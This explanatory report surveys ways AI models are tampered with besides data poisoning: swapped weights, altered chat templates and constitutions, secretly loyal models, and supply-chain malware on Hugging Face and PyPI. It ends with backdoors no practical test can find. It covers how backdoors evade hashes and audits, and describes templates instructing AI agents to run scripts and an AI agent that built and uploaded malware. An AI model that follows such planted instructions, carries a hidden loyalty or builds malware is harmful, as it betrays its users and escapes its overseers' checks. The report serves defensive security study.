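# Tampering with AI models by routes other than poisoned training data

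## The parts of an AI model and the points at which they can be altered

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It consists of billions of learned numbers, software that does the arithmetic, and a few smaller files and instructions that shape its input and output. Anyone who can alter one of these parts may be able to make the model misbehave.

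According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, researchers who study attacks have most often planted such behaviour through data poisoning. This means placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Attackers can also use other methods, and specialists disagree about how dangerous these are and how easily an inspector would notice them.

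### One model from training to service

Suppose a company trains a model and publishes it for anyone to download. A volunteer makes a smaller version, and a bank runs that version as an assistant for its customers.

The company first chooses an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that will process text. These operations contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In pretraining, the training code gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion fragments for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers scrape so much of the web because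 they need text on this scale. The training code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. An attacker may also interfere with the code itself, and the taxonomy lists control over it, including its random number generator and third-party libraries, as a distinct capability.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first had people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People then compared competing answers, and the developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the main model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and the training code adjusted the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers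 more likely. Someone who changes how the software computes this score, called the reward signal, changes what the model learns, even if every written example stays the same. OpenAI did not release the reward model, so outsiders could not check it.

Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a small file of weights that changes a base model's behaviour, instead of rewriting the whole model. People share adapters separately from base models, so a single assistant may run on weights from two unrelated developers.

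Before release, the company evaluates a checkpoint with sets of questions and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The tests are not part of the model, but they decide whether it ships, so an attacker who alters the questions, the scoring or the copy under test could get a bad model approved. Even without tampering, these tests have limits. *0. AI Security Overview*, the opening chapter of a guide that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains with over 170 expert authors, cautions that evaluation describes behaviour without proving correctness, and that a result holds for a particular model version, configuration and setting.

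The volunteer now converts the published model by quantization, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues say this usually means going from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. At 4 bits, the weights take up an eighth of the space. Conversion rewrites nearly all the stored numbers, so the bank receives a file that the company never tested, even when everyone involved is honest.

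A model is packaged with other components it needs to run: configuration files, sometimes program code, and a tokenizer, which splits text into fragments and numbers them. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* warns that a change to any required file may introduce malicious behaviour or make the model perform worse. Another component is the chat template, a text pattern that arranges messages before the model reads them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that a tampered template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

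Finally, the bank loads everything into inference software, which performs the model's calculations and returns text. The bank also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. An intruder on the bank's servers could alter the prompt, the software or the weights in memory. If the bank had rented a hosted model instead, the supplier would control the weights and the systems that run them. The bank would still be responsible for its own prompts, data and permissions, and it would have no weights file to inspect.

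### What sets data poisoning apart

In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data, and the developer's own code, working as intended, adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Very few examples may be enough. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions successful attacks that poisoned as little as 0.005 per cent of the data. Even so, an auditor has at least a chance of finding the planted examples, because they are in the dataset.

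Tampering with any part other than the training data leaves that data clean, so an auditor could read every line of it without finding any sign of a rewritten reward signal or a tampered template. The attacker also needs a different kind of access, such as a login to the training cluster or a popular account on a file-sharing site, whereas a data poisoner may need only a web page that the developer will scrape. This report treats the other routes separately because they require different access and leave different traces.

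One common case blurs the line between poisoning training data and tampering with weights. An attacker downloads a model, trains it privately on harmful examples and publishes the result under a trustworthy name. The victim never receives the harmful examples, so from their side this is a swap attack, in which a compromised version replaces a legitimate part of an AI system, and it belongs with weight tampering. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that sorts attacks by stage, likewise puts tampered pretrained weights in a separate supply-chain group. Some attacks in that group persist when the victim fine-tunes the model, and in at least one the backdoor emerges only after fine-tuning.

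### What the tampering is for

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses the term "AI integrity" to mean that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorised changes to its behaviour. The institute's *AI Integrity* divides violations by purpose into model sabotage and model subversion. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, as when a rival firm's coding assistant begins to miss bugs it used to catch. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker's ends, as when a shopping assistant recommends the attacker's products regardless of what the customer needs.

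Much of the technical literature concerns backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except when a request mentions a certain company, in which case it leaves a security hole. Leaving the hole is the backdoor, and the company's name is the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack in which the trigger is the topic of the conversation rather than a fixed phrase, so an innocent user can set it off.

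A secret loyalty is a broader, concealed disposition to advance one actor's interests across many situations. A ministry's AI assistant with a secret loyalty to a contractor might soften a critical audit, rank the contractor's bid first and leave an awkward email out of a summary, with no single trigger linking these acts. IAPS ranks secret loyalties as the most sophisticated form of subversion. It places them above basic backdoors, which it considers already feasible, and a general political slant, which ordinary testing reveals fairly easily. When it wrote, IAPS thought that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this way, but expected that they might soon acquire them.

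OWASP and IAPS use the word "sabotage" differently. OWASP uses it for poisoning that spoils a model's answers to regular inputs, as opposed to a backdoor. If a model becomes incompetent only when its input contains a trigger, IAPS would call that sabotage and OWASP would call it a backdoor. Ordinary tests reveal sabotage in OWASP's sense, because it affects answers to regular inputs.

### Threat level and detectability

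Threat level is one of two measures for comparing such different kinds of tampering. It combines the access an attacker needs, the cost, the number of users the change reaches and the harm it could do. There is no agreed formula for combining these factors, and one can raise the threat level while another lowers it. An attacker can rewrite the bank's system prompt with one break-in, but the change affects only that bank's customers. To rewrite the company's training code, an attacker has to get past the company's defences, perhaps with an insider's help, but the change affects everyone who later uses the model or anything built from it.

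Detectability depends heavily on what the inspector has to work with.

If a trusted reference copy of a model exists, the basic check is to compare its hash with that of the suspect model. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. If any part of the file changes, even one digit of one weight, the hash changes too. The company publishes the hash of its model, the bank computes the hash of what it downloaded, and a mismatch proves that the files differ. A match shows only that the bank has the same file the company hashed, so it won't reveal tampering that happened before then. The check also covers only the files that were hashed, so a hash of the weights won't detect changes to a chat template stored elsewhere. An honest quantized copy has a different hash from its original, so a bank that downloaded the volunteer's version can't check it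 against the company's hash. Systems of signatures and provenance, meaning verifiable records of where a model came from and what was done to it, are meant to fill some of these gaps.

An inspector with only the suspect file can list its layers, scan it for hidden program code and analyse the weights, but has nothing to compare them with. The inspector cannot check the weights by reading them, as a reviewer would read source code, because model parameters "make no sense to the human eye", as OWASP puts it. Whether statistical methods can do better is one of the main points in dispute.

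An inspector who can only send queries, like the customer of a hosted model, has to observe the misbehaviour directly, which is hard when the trigger is rare. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary request out of a million, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. That chance is still about 90 per cent after 100,000 requests, and a tester would need roughly three million requests for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. The tester would then also have to recognise the answer as wrong. Targeted searches can improve on random ones, but the attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger.

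Security researchers often distinguish "white-box" from "black-box" access. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms for what an attacker knows, from full knowledge of the system (white-box) to almost none (black-box), with "grey-box" in between. IAPS uses them for auditing, where black-box auditing studies outputs and white-box auditing examines the weights. Whether the auditor has a reference copy of the model can matter more than either distinction, but neither usage covers it.

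Experiments often measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor produces the attacker's result. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that a detector wrongly flags. Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can be a burden, because a scan of 100,000 clean models would raise 1,000 false alarms.

### How official taxonomies divide the attacks

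Government bodies and standards groups classify attacks on AI systems in different ways. NIST's taxonomy sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host models to ordinary cybersecurity. The OWASP guide sorts threats by when and where they occur, with one chapter on development and another, *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, on systems already in operation. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, groups twelve attack types by the surface the attacker touches (training, model, input or output). It also states the access that each attack assumes, from distributing a malicious adapter to reaching a machine's physical memory.

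| What the attacker changes | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP | AISI Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Training code | Model poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Weights, before deployment | Model poisoning | Development-environment or supply-chain model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Architecture | Backdoor poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | No type of its own |
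| Program code hidden in a model file | Model poisoning | Development-environment model poisoning | Code injection |
| Weights in a running system | Left to cybersecurity if the platform is the target | Direct runtime model poisoning | Side-channel, if the attacker reaches the memory |
| Stored system prompt | No type of its own | Augmentation data manipulation | No type of its own |

The three agree about training data but differ on the other parts. OWASP groups the system prompt with documents and other material that software adds to a model's input, and calls manipulation of such material "very similar to data poisoning". The effect on users may well be similar, but changing a system prompt involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Restoring the old prompt therefore undoes the damage, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

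The categories also vary, even within one organisation. In its second edition, AISI Japan renamed "adversarial fine-tuning" as "post-training model manipulation", which now includes pruning (removing parts of a network) and unlearning (making a model forget selected material). OWASP's guide puts supply-chain tampering under a broad heading of model poisoning. But its separate list of top risks for language model applications, which OWASP (2026) reissued in August, has one entry for supply chain risks and another for "data and model poisoning", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A statistic about "poisoning" may therefore include or leave out swapped files and altered code, depending on which definition the person counting used.

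## The case that poisoned data is the main danger and other tampering is easy to detect

A company that trains a frontier model cannot guard every part of it equally well. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at IAPS, argues that protecting the training data matters most. In their IAPS report, he and Onni Aarne name data poisoning as the main route to both model sabotage and model subversion. They give most other tampering a lower priority because developers can detect it fairly easily, but they make an exception for swap attacks.

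### Why poisoning comes first

A wide range of attackers could poison web data because they need no access to the company. IAPS thinks even terrorist groups with small budgets and modest skills could attempt crude poisoning of public datasets.

Poisoners also need very little material. IAPS cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers backdoored models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights with 250 malicious documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats from generative AI, concludes from the same result that success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A larger dataset therefore doesn't dilute the poison but does make it harder to find. If 250 planted documents are among a billion, an auditor who reads 100,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding even one. The review estimates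 that poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, would cost roughly $60.

Training on poisoned examples is still ordinary training, so the finished weights look like those of any other model. Banerjee writes that poisoning can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in them. The company's own records are little help, because every measurement and checkpoint saved after the poisoning comes from a poisoned model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent language models, describes some detectors that query the finished model and others that analyse its weights. Both kinds can work, but they often fail when the poisoning has no trigger.

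That leaves inspecting the data, and recent experiments have weakened this defence too. Banerjee describes one in which a model prompted to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model built on the same base picked up the preference from the numbers alone. Researchers call this subliminal learning. IAPS reports an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model screening the data failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

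There is less evidence from real systems. IAPS says that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee's earlier post describes a different case, in which Pliny backdoored xAI's Grok 4 by accident. Pliny had posted on X many prompts for defeating safety guardrails, and xAI trained Grok 4 on data from X. Banerjee wrote in that post that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. He also looked at the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles designed to attract AI developers' web crawlers, and found no good evidence that it had changed a model's behaviour through training. Poisoners outside an AI developer cannot control whether their text survives filtering, or whether later training removes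 its effect.

### Pruning and noise

For contrast, IAPS gives two examples of direct changes to weights. The first is unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero. Training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts and rarely leaves one at exactly zero, so an inspector with only the suspect file can detect heavy pruning by counting zeros. However, honest developers also prune models to save computing power, so an inspector can't tell from the count who did it.

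The second example is weight noising, which adds a small random amount to each weight. The new weights look as ordinary as the old ones, but they work together less well, so the model's predictions get worse. Developers measure prediction quality with the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text fragment that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Developers routinely record each checkpoint's loss on text held back from training.

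In a hypothetical example, an intruder adds noise to the last of five stored checkpoints, and an engineer later measures all five again.

| Training step | Loss in the log | Loss measured again from the stored file |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 20,000 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 30,000 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 40,000 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 50,000 | 2.28 | 2.74 |

A loss of 2.28 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of *e*^−2.28, or about 10 per cent. At 2.74, the probability is about 6.5 per cent. The last file now predicts text worse than the checkpoint from step 20,000, and training without tampering would very rarely undo so much progress in one interval. Even without the original log entry, the engineer could see that the last value breaks the trend.

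If someone had poisoned the data at step 30,000 instead, the two columns would agree in every row, because the log would already describe the poisoned model. The loss curve would also look normal, since a few hundred documents among millions would barely change the average loss. The core of the IAPS argument is that tampering with a stored file, unlike poisoning, creates a mismatch with the model's recorded history.

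### The exception for swaps

In a swap attack on weights, someone trains a compromised model separately and puts it where the company's servers load the legitimate one. Banerjee points out that this bypasses every defence based on data, however clean the company's training data is. The filters and records cover only the legitimate model, which users no longer reach.

Banerjee proposes that a company that could guarantee nobody had altered its record of the training data could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This should reveal any backdoor learned from that data, along with its trigger. Banerjee warns that the test would be expensive and that such guarantees are hard to achieve. But it could also fail to expose a swapped model, even if the company did everything right, because the attacker's trigger may never have been in the company's data. The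 loss might not rise either, since the attacker can train the replacement to predict ordinary text as well as the original does. Banerjee's remedy is to keep signed records of a model's origin and regularly check the running weights against a reference hash.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the exception much more weight. Forethought treats sophisticated poisoning as the main concern only at companies that already prevent model swaps. At other companies, it thinks the easiest attack is probably to swap in a secretly loyal model, and it suspects that frontier companies do not yet prevent this. It calls the piece a rough research note and offers no survey of company practice. Despite rating the threat this highly, Forethought would give only about 5 per cent of additional research effort to the case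 where swaps remain possible, because the solution has to come from ordinary information security and machine-learning research can't provide it.

Forethought's definition of a swap includes replacing a deployed model's prompt. An attacker could also replace the document that specifies a model's values, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec. In some training, an AI system scores answers against such a document, so anyone who rewrites it changes what the training rewards. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, Banerjee proposes letting only the alignment team edit the document and requiring several people to approve each change. He also wants many employees to have access to it, so that someone would notice a plainly worded clause favouring one person.

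### An earlier ranking of routes

That post also rates how plausible it is that an attacker could create a secretly loyal model by each of ten routes.

| Plausibility | Route |
|---|---|
| Very high | Directing an automated AI researcher to find a new method |
| High | A concealed clause in the system prompt; a change to the constitution or Model Spec |
| Medium | Fine-tuning on examples that contain a trigger; subliminal learning; tampering with connected tools, stored documents or other components |
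| Low | A readable clause in the system prompt; corrupted human feedback; corrupted reinforcement-learning environments; poisoned pretraining data |

Banerjee explains most of the ratings, although a footnote to them reads "Based on vibes". He thinks a readable clause in the system prompt is implausible because the attacker would have to overwrite the prompt on all the relevant systems, hide it from everyone except allies and stop users from leaking it. Corrupting human feedback would mean either doing an enormous amount of rating work or compromising anonymous raters, which would probably leave a paper trail. He was not sure how an attack would work through reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

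His low rating for poisoned pretraining data is surprising because IAPS later called it a primary route. In 2025 he estimated that a very basic backdoor might need only 0.0001 per cent of a pretraining dataset to be poisoned. He guessed that a sophisticated loyalty could take 0.01 per cent, which a company might notice. He also doubted that a model could adopt such a loyalty so early in training, and later training might remove it. The two rankings are compatible because the 2025 post covers only secret loyalties, while IAPS also counts sabotage and simpler backdoors. The IAPS report still says it is unclear whether pretraining poisoning can produce a sophisticated loyalty.

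Outsiders can poison pretraining data, but with little precision. Poisoning the smaller datasets used after pretraining gives an attacker more control, but IAPS says it usually takes insider access, and an insider might be able to swap the weights or edit the constitution instead. The ease of poisoning from outside is therefore a good reason to worry about basic backdoors, but a weaker reason to rank poisoning first among the ways to create secret loyalties, where the stakes are highest.

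The high rating for a concealed clause in the system prompt is also questionable. An ordinary model could not interpret the clause, so the attacker would also have to get an altered model into service, as Banerjee acknowledges. He calls this the main difficulty with fine-tuning on triggered examples, yet rates that route only medium. He estimated that training a simple backdoor would cost about $30, and wondered whether the method could produce anything as complex as a secret loyalty. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* has since reported that proof-of-concept loyalties that escape black-box audits can already be trained into models with downloadable weights.

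Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, still considers an automated AI researcher the most likely way to make an AI secretly loyal. He expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can train their own successors, because the work would be too hard for one person without their help. But the attacker would have to tell the AI what to do, probably in plain language, and a company that monitors its employees' conversations with AI systems could catch the request. The automated researcher might use either poisoned data or another form of tampering.

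### What the argument assumes

Pruning and noising damage a model indiscriminately, so they show up in a count of zeros or a loss curve. An attacker who wants a backdoor needs the model to keep working, and a precise edit to a few chosen weights might disturb neither measure. The examples are therefore better evidence that developers can detect careless sabotage than that they can detect tampering with weights in general. Even for sabotage, Banerjee concedes that some attacks could harm a model's work in the real world without lowering its benchmark scores. IAPS excludes bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow development, though it considers them quite plausible, so its ranking does not show how important they are.

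The argument also depends on good records. An inspector needs the logged losses or an earlier checkpoint to recognise noise, and a trusted reference copy or its hash to recognise a swap. A frontier developer can keep all of these, but a bank that downloads a volunteer's quantized model usually has neither a training log nor a usable hash from the developer.

Finally, these checks work only if someone runs them. Banerjee says he wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to do so, even though they hold the evidence. In May 2026 he was still not confident that frontier companies had the necessary monitoring, logging and security. People who download models may skip the checks too. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?*, comparing hashes would expose an edited model republished under its original name, but not all users know to do this or do it regularly.

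## The case that attackers will come through shared files and software

Someone who downloads a model often has no trustworthy hash for it and may not know who made the copy. Security practitioners tend to expect attackers to exploit this before trying anything as slow and uncertain as poisoning a frontier company's training data. On this view, an attacker takes the easiest way in, which is usually a model file that people will download, a software package that other programs install automatically, or a stolen password or key. None of these requires much knowledge of machine learning. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel advise companies to treat every pretrained model as untrusted until they have checked it.

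The evidence that attackers will come through shared files and software is mostly from real incidents, many of them in 2026, whereas much of the evidence about data poisoning is from experiments.

### How copies of a model spread

Hugging Face is a website where anyone with an account can publish AI models. In November 2026 it had about 3.27 million public model repositories, which are folders of files under one account's control. After a developer publishes a model there, other people convert it, fine-tune it, or merge it with other models by combining their weights, then publish the results under their own names. Many conversions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file for use on an ordinary computer. A hobbyist might run a GGUF conversion of a merger of two fine-tuned models, which four people who have never met produced without the original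 developer ever seeing the file.

Some people remove a model's safety guardrails and openly label the result with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that these models often come from someone other than the original developer, so a user has to trust that person too.

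A repository's name is little help in telling whether a model is genuine, because anyone can use a famous model's name. Cornelißen describes an account that created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon. Verma and Patel add that developers rarely sign their models and often don't say how they trained or tuned them.

### Malicious code and hidden behaviour

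Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights.

An attacker who tampers with the code hides ordinary malware in the model's files or in software that comes with them. When the victim loads the model, the computer runs the malware, which might steal passwords. Microsoft treats malware scanners as part of the first line of defence because they search for known malicious programs and risky types of file.

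An attacker can tamper with a model's weights by training a backdoor into them. The weights contain no malicious program, so loading the model runs nothing harmful and a malware scanner finds nothing. Microsoft has built a research tool that searches weights for backdoors. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, and Microsoft recommends combining it with other defences.

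Malicious code can enter a model download in several ways. Some older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using such files on Hugging Face to install remote-access trojans, which let an outsider control the victim's computer. Other models come with Python code that the loading software runs if the user allows it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern.

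SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for loading models. An attacker could use a malicious configuration file to run code on a victim's machine, even if the victim had switched off permission to run code.

Scanners also miss malicious code that they could in principle find. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site scans only files smaller than 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, so the limit excludes the main file of many popular models.

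### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Verma and Patel cite a study by the software security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Four reports from 2026 show more of what attackers do there. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* describes a fake version of an OpenAI release. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* covers a campaign that the company Pluto Security uncovered. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* describes fake models that an AI agent built and uploaded. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reports a scan of every public model repository on the site.

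| Report | Malicious repositories | Downloads | What the attacker delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, May | 1, and 6 related ones | About 244,000 for the main one, almost certainly inflated | Program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets |
| Antipov, October | 31 | More than 32,000 | Cryptocurrency miners and remote access |
| ThreatRoundup, November | 13 | No known victims | Program that steals credentials |
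| Düzgün, November | 5 | 2,428 | Remote-access trojan, or instructions for AI agents to run a script |

The fake OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. All but ten of its 667 likes came from accounts whose names followed two obviously automatic patterns. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its rules and removed it. Download counts are therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness or of how many people an attack reached.

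The most popular repository in the Pluto Security case had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners that Hugging Face uses did not catch it. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, the attacker came back within days with 19 more repositories.

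Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 repositories on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The 2,428 downloads date from the following day. The title mentions "victims", but Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a trojan attached after the end of the model data, where the usual loading programs do not read, so opening the file did no harm. The attacker uploaded the files with clean chat templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so a user who inspected them before then would have found nothing wrong. The new templates made the model prompt the user to run a command that would release the trojan. In the other three models, altered templates contained instructions for AI agents to download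 and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Cornelißen found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a file with the same hash as a file in one of them, so disabling the repositories had not removed every copy. The file's page on Ollama showed 173 downloads.

Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000. JFrog's rate was about 260 times higher, at about one in 2,500, but the two rates can't be used to measure how much safer Hugging Face became. JFrog counted models with malicious code, whereas Düzgün's five are a minimum for one kind of attack, malicious GGUF models that were still online on the day of the scan. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in the ThreatRoundup report two days earlier.

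Some attackers use Hugging Face to spread malware unrelated to AI models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces, the site's pages for hosting small applications, to promote fake cheats for computer games.

### Compromised tools in AI pipelines

Attackers can also target the software around a model rather than the model itself. Developers build AI systems from packages that other people maintain, and automated pipelines download these packages, test them and produce new releases. The pipelines often hold passwords and keys for the developer's other systems, so a single malicious package can give an attacker access to all of those systems.

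Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security, scans software for vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into Trivy's official releases, using access left over from a break-in that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code. Pipelines that had relied on the same labelled version for months began running the attackers' code without any visible change. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked fine.

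The same group attacked Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The next day it compromised LiteLLM, a package that lets programs send requests to models from many different companies. In their *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers say they believe the attack began with their use of Trivy. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, confirms in its *Incident Report* (2026) that an exposure through Trivy led to malicious releases of LiteLLM and a second package, telnyx.

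LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but the times given in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) are almost three hours apart. Even the shorter period was long enough to do damage. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Hnyk also identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. Many people could therefore have installed the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

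In May, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package as part of a campaign involving more than 170 packages, according to LiteLLM's incident reports (2026). LiteLLM did not use that package and was unaffected, but an attack in October did affect it.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second compromise to a file that someone at LiteLLM published by accident on 27 May. It contained a master key to an experimental system. The company quickly removed the file and decided to cancel the key, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the system and found a token with owner-level control of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub. On 21 October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, which PyPI users could download for about an hour and 45 minutes. LiteLLM had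 tightened its release process after March, but an intruder with an owner's token could switch off the restrictions.

The October attack fits the practitioners' argument very well. The intruder needed one forgotten key and ordinary knowledge of software releases. Jensen and Wang say the intruder searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for keys to AI companies' model services.

### Stolen passwords and altered models

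These incidents are good evidence that attackers can get into AI supply chains with little effort, but much weaker evidence that they use this access to change how AI models behave. In nearly every case the attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, and used a model at most as bait. The November templates came closest to changing model behavior, since they altered what the models told users and agents, but the attackers didn't change the weights and were again trying to get people to run a program.

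Verma and Patel include one case study of altered models, taken from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The 2023 entry describes how weaknesses in cloud registries allowed backdoored models to reach users through trusted channels. Verma and Patel do not name a victim in their summary.

Money probably explains much of the pattern. A thief can use or sell a stolen password the same day. A backdoor in a model is useful to an attacker only if the right people use that model for the right task, and the attacker may wait months to find out whether they do. Backdoors are therefore unattractive to the criminals behind most publicly known attacks. A government or a business rival might have more patience and a specific target.

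Such an attacker could still use the same openings. The malicious code in March was in LiteLLM's gateway, which passes requests to models and returns their answers, so an attacker could have used it to tamper with the answers instead of stealing keys. The thousands of uncensored models also show that many people already know how to alter a model's behaviour and find users for the result. Those users expect the model to behave differently from the original, so they have no obvious way to tell whether its maker also changed something else.

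This kind of tampering is also likely to be missing from the public record, because a model that gives slightly worse advice about one company would show none of the signs that expose malware. Malware contacts outside servers, slows computers down and sends money to wallets that investigators can watch. Attackers also make mistakes. Pluto Security found the first wave of its campaign because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, and the AI agent in the ThreatRoundup report ran its malware on its own machine and published its own keys.

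The size of the gap depends on how likely discovery is. Suppose *N* models with hidden changes are in circulation, and investigators have an independent chance *d* of exposing each one. The chance that they expose none is (1 − *d*)^*N*. If *d* is 90 per cent, they would miss two such models only 1 per cent of the time, so an empty record would be reassuring. If *d* is 1 per cent, there could be 69 such models and still an even chance that nobody had found any. No one has a reliable estimate of *d* for hidden behaviour in weights, so an empty record could mean dozens of successful attacks or none. Practitioners who warn of widespread undetected attacks and sceptics who doubt them are equally short of evidence.

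The victims in these incidents were mainly people who download models from strangers and developers who rely on small software projects. For them, a malicious file or package is a more immediate danger than poisoned pretraining data. The risk is different for a frontier company that trains its own models, and none of these cases shows an outsider replacing such a company's weights. The cases do lend some support to Forethought's suspicion that companies are not ready to prevent swaps. LiteLLM had good reason to be careful after March, but seven months later an intruder took over its releases with a key that the company had already marked for cancellation.

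## The case that whoever controls training can hide a change from inspection

Most of the checks described so far compare a suspect model with something trusted, such as a reference copy, a training log or a developer's hash. They fail if the attacker runs the training, because that person can alter the model before anyone computes its hash. The altered model then becomes the official copy and passes every later comparison. People who see this as the most serious danger offer a mathematical argument that some changes to a model are impossible to find. They also argue that the people best placed to make such changes are the hardest to stop.

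### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

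The researchers proved that in some cases the bank could not discover the backdoor, but the result depends on what the bank can inspect. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one just by sending queries. It is white-box undetectable if nobody can tell them apart even with access to all the weights. Both definitions consider only tests that run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

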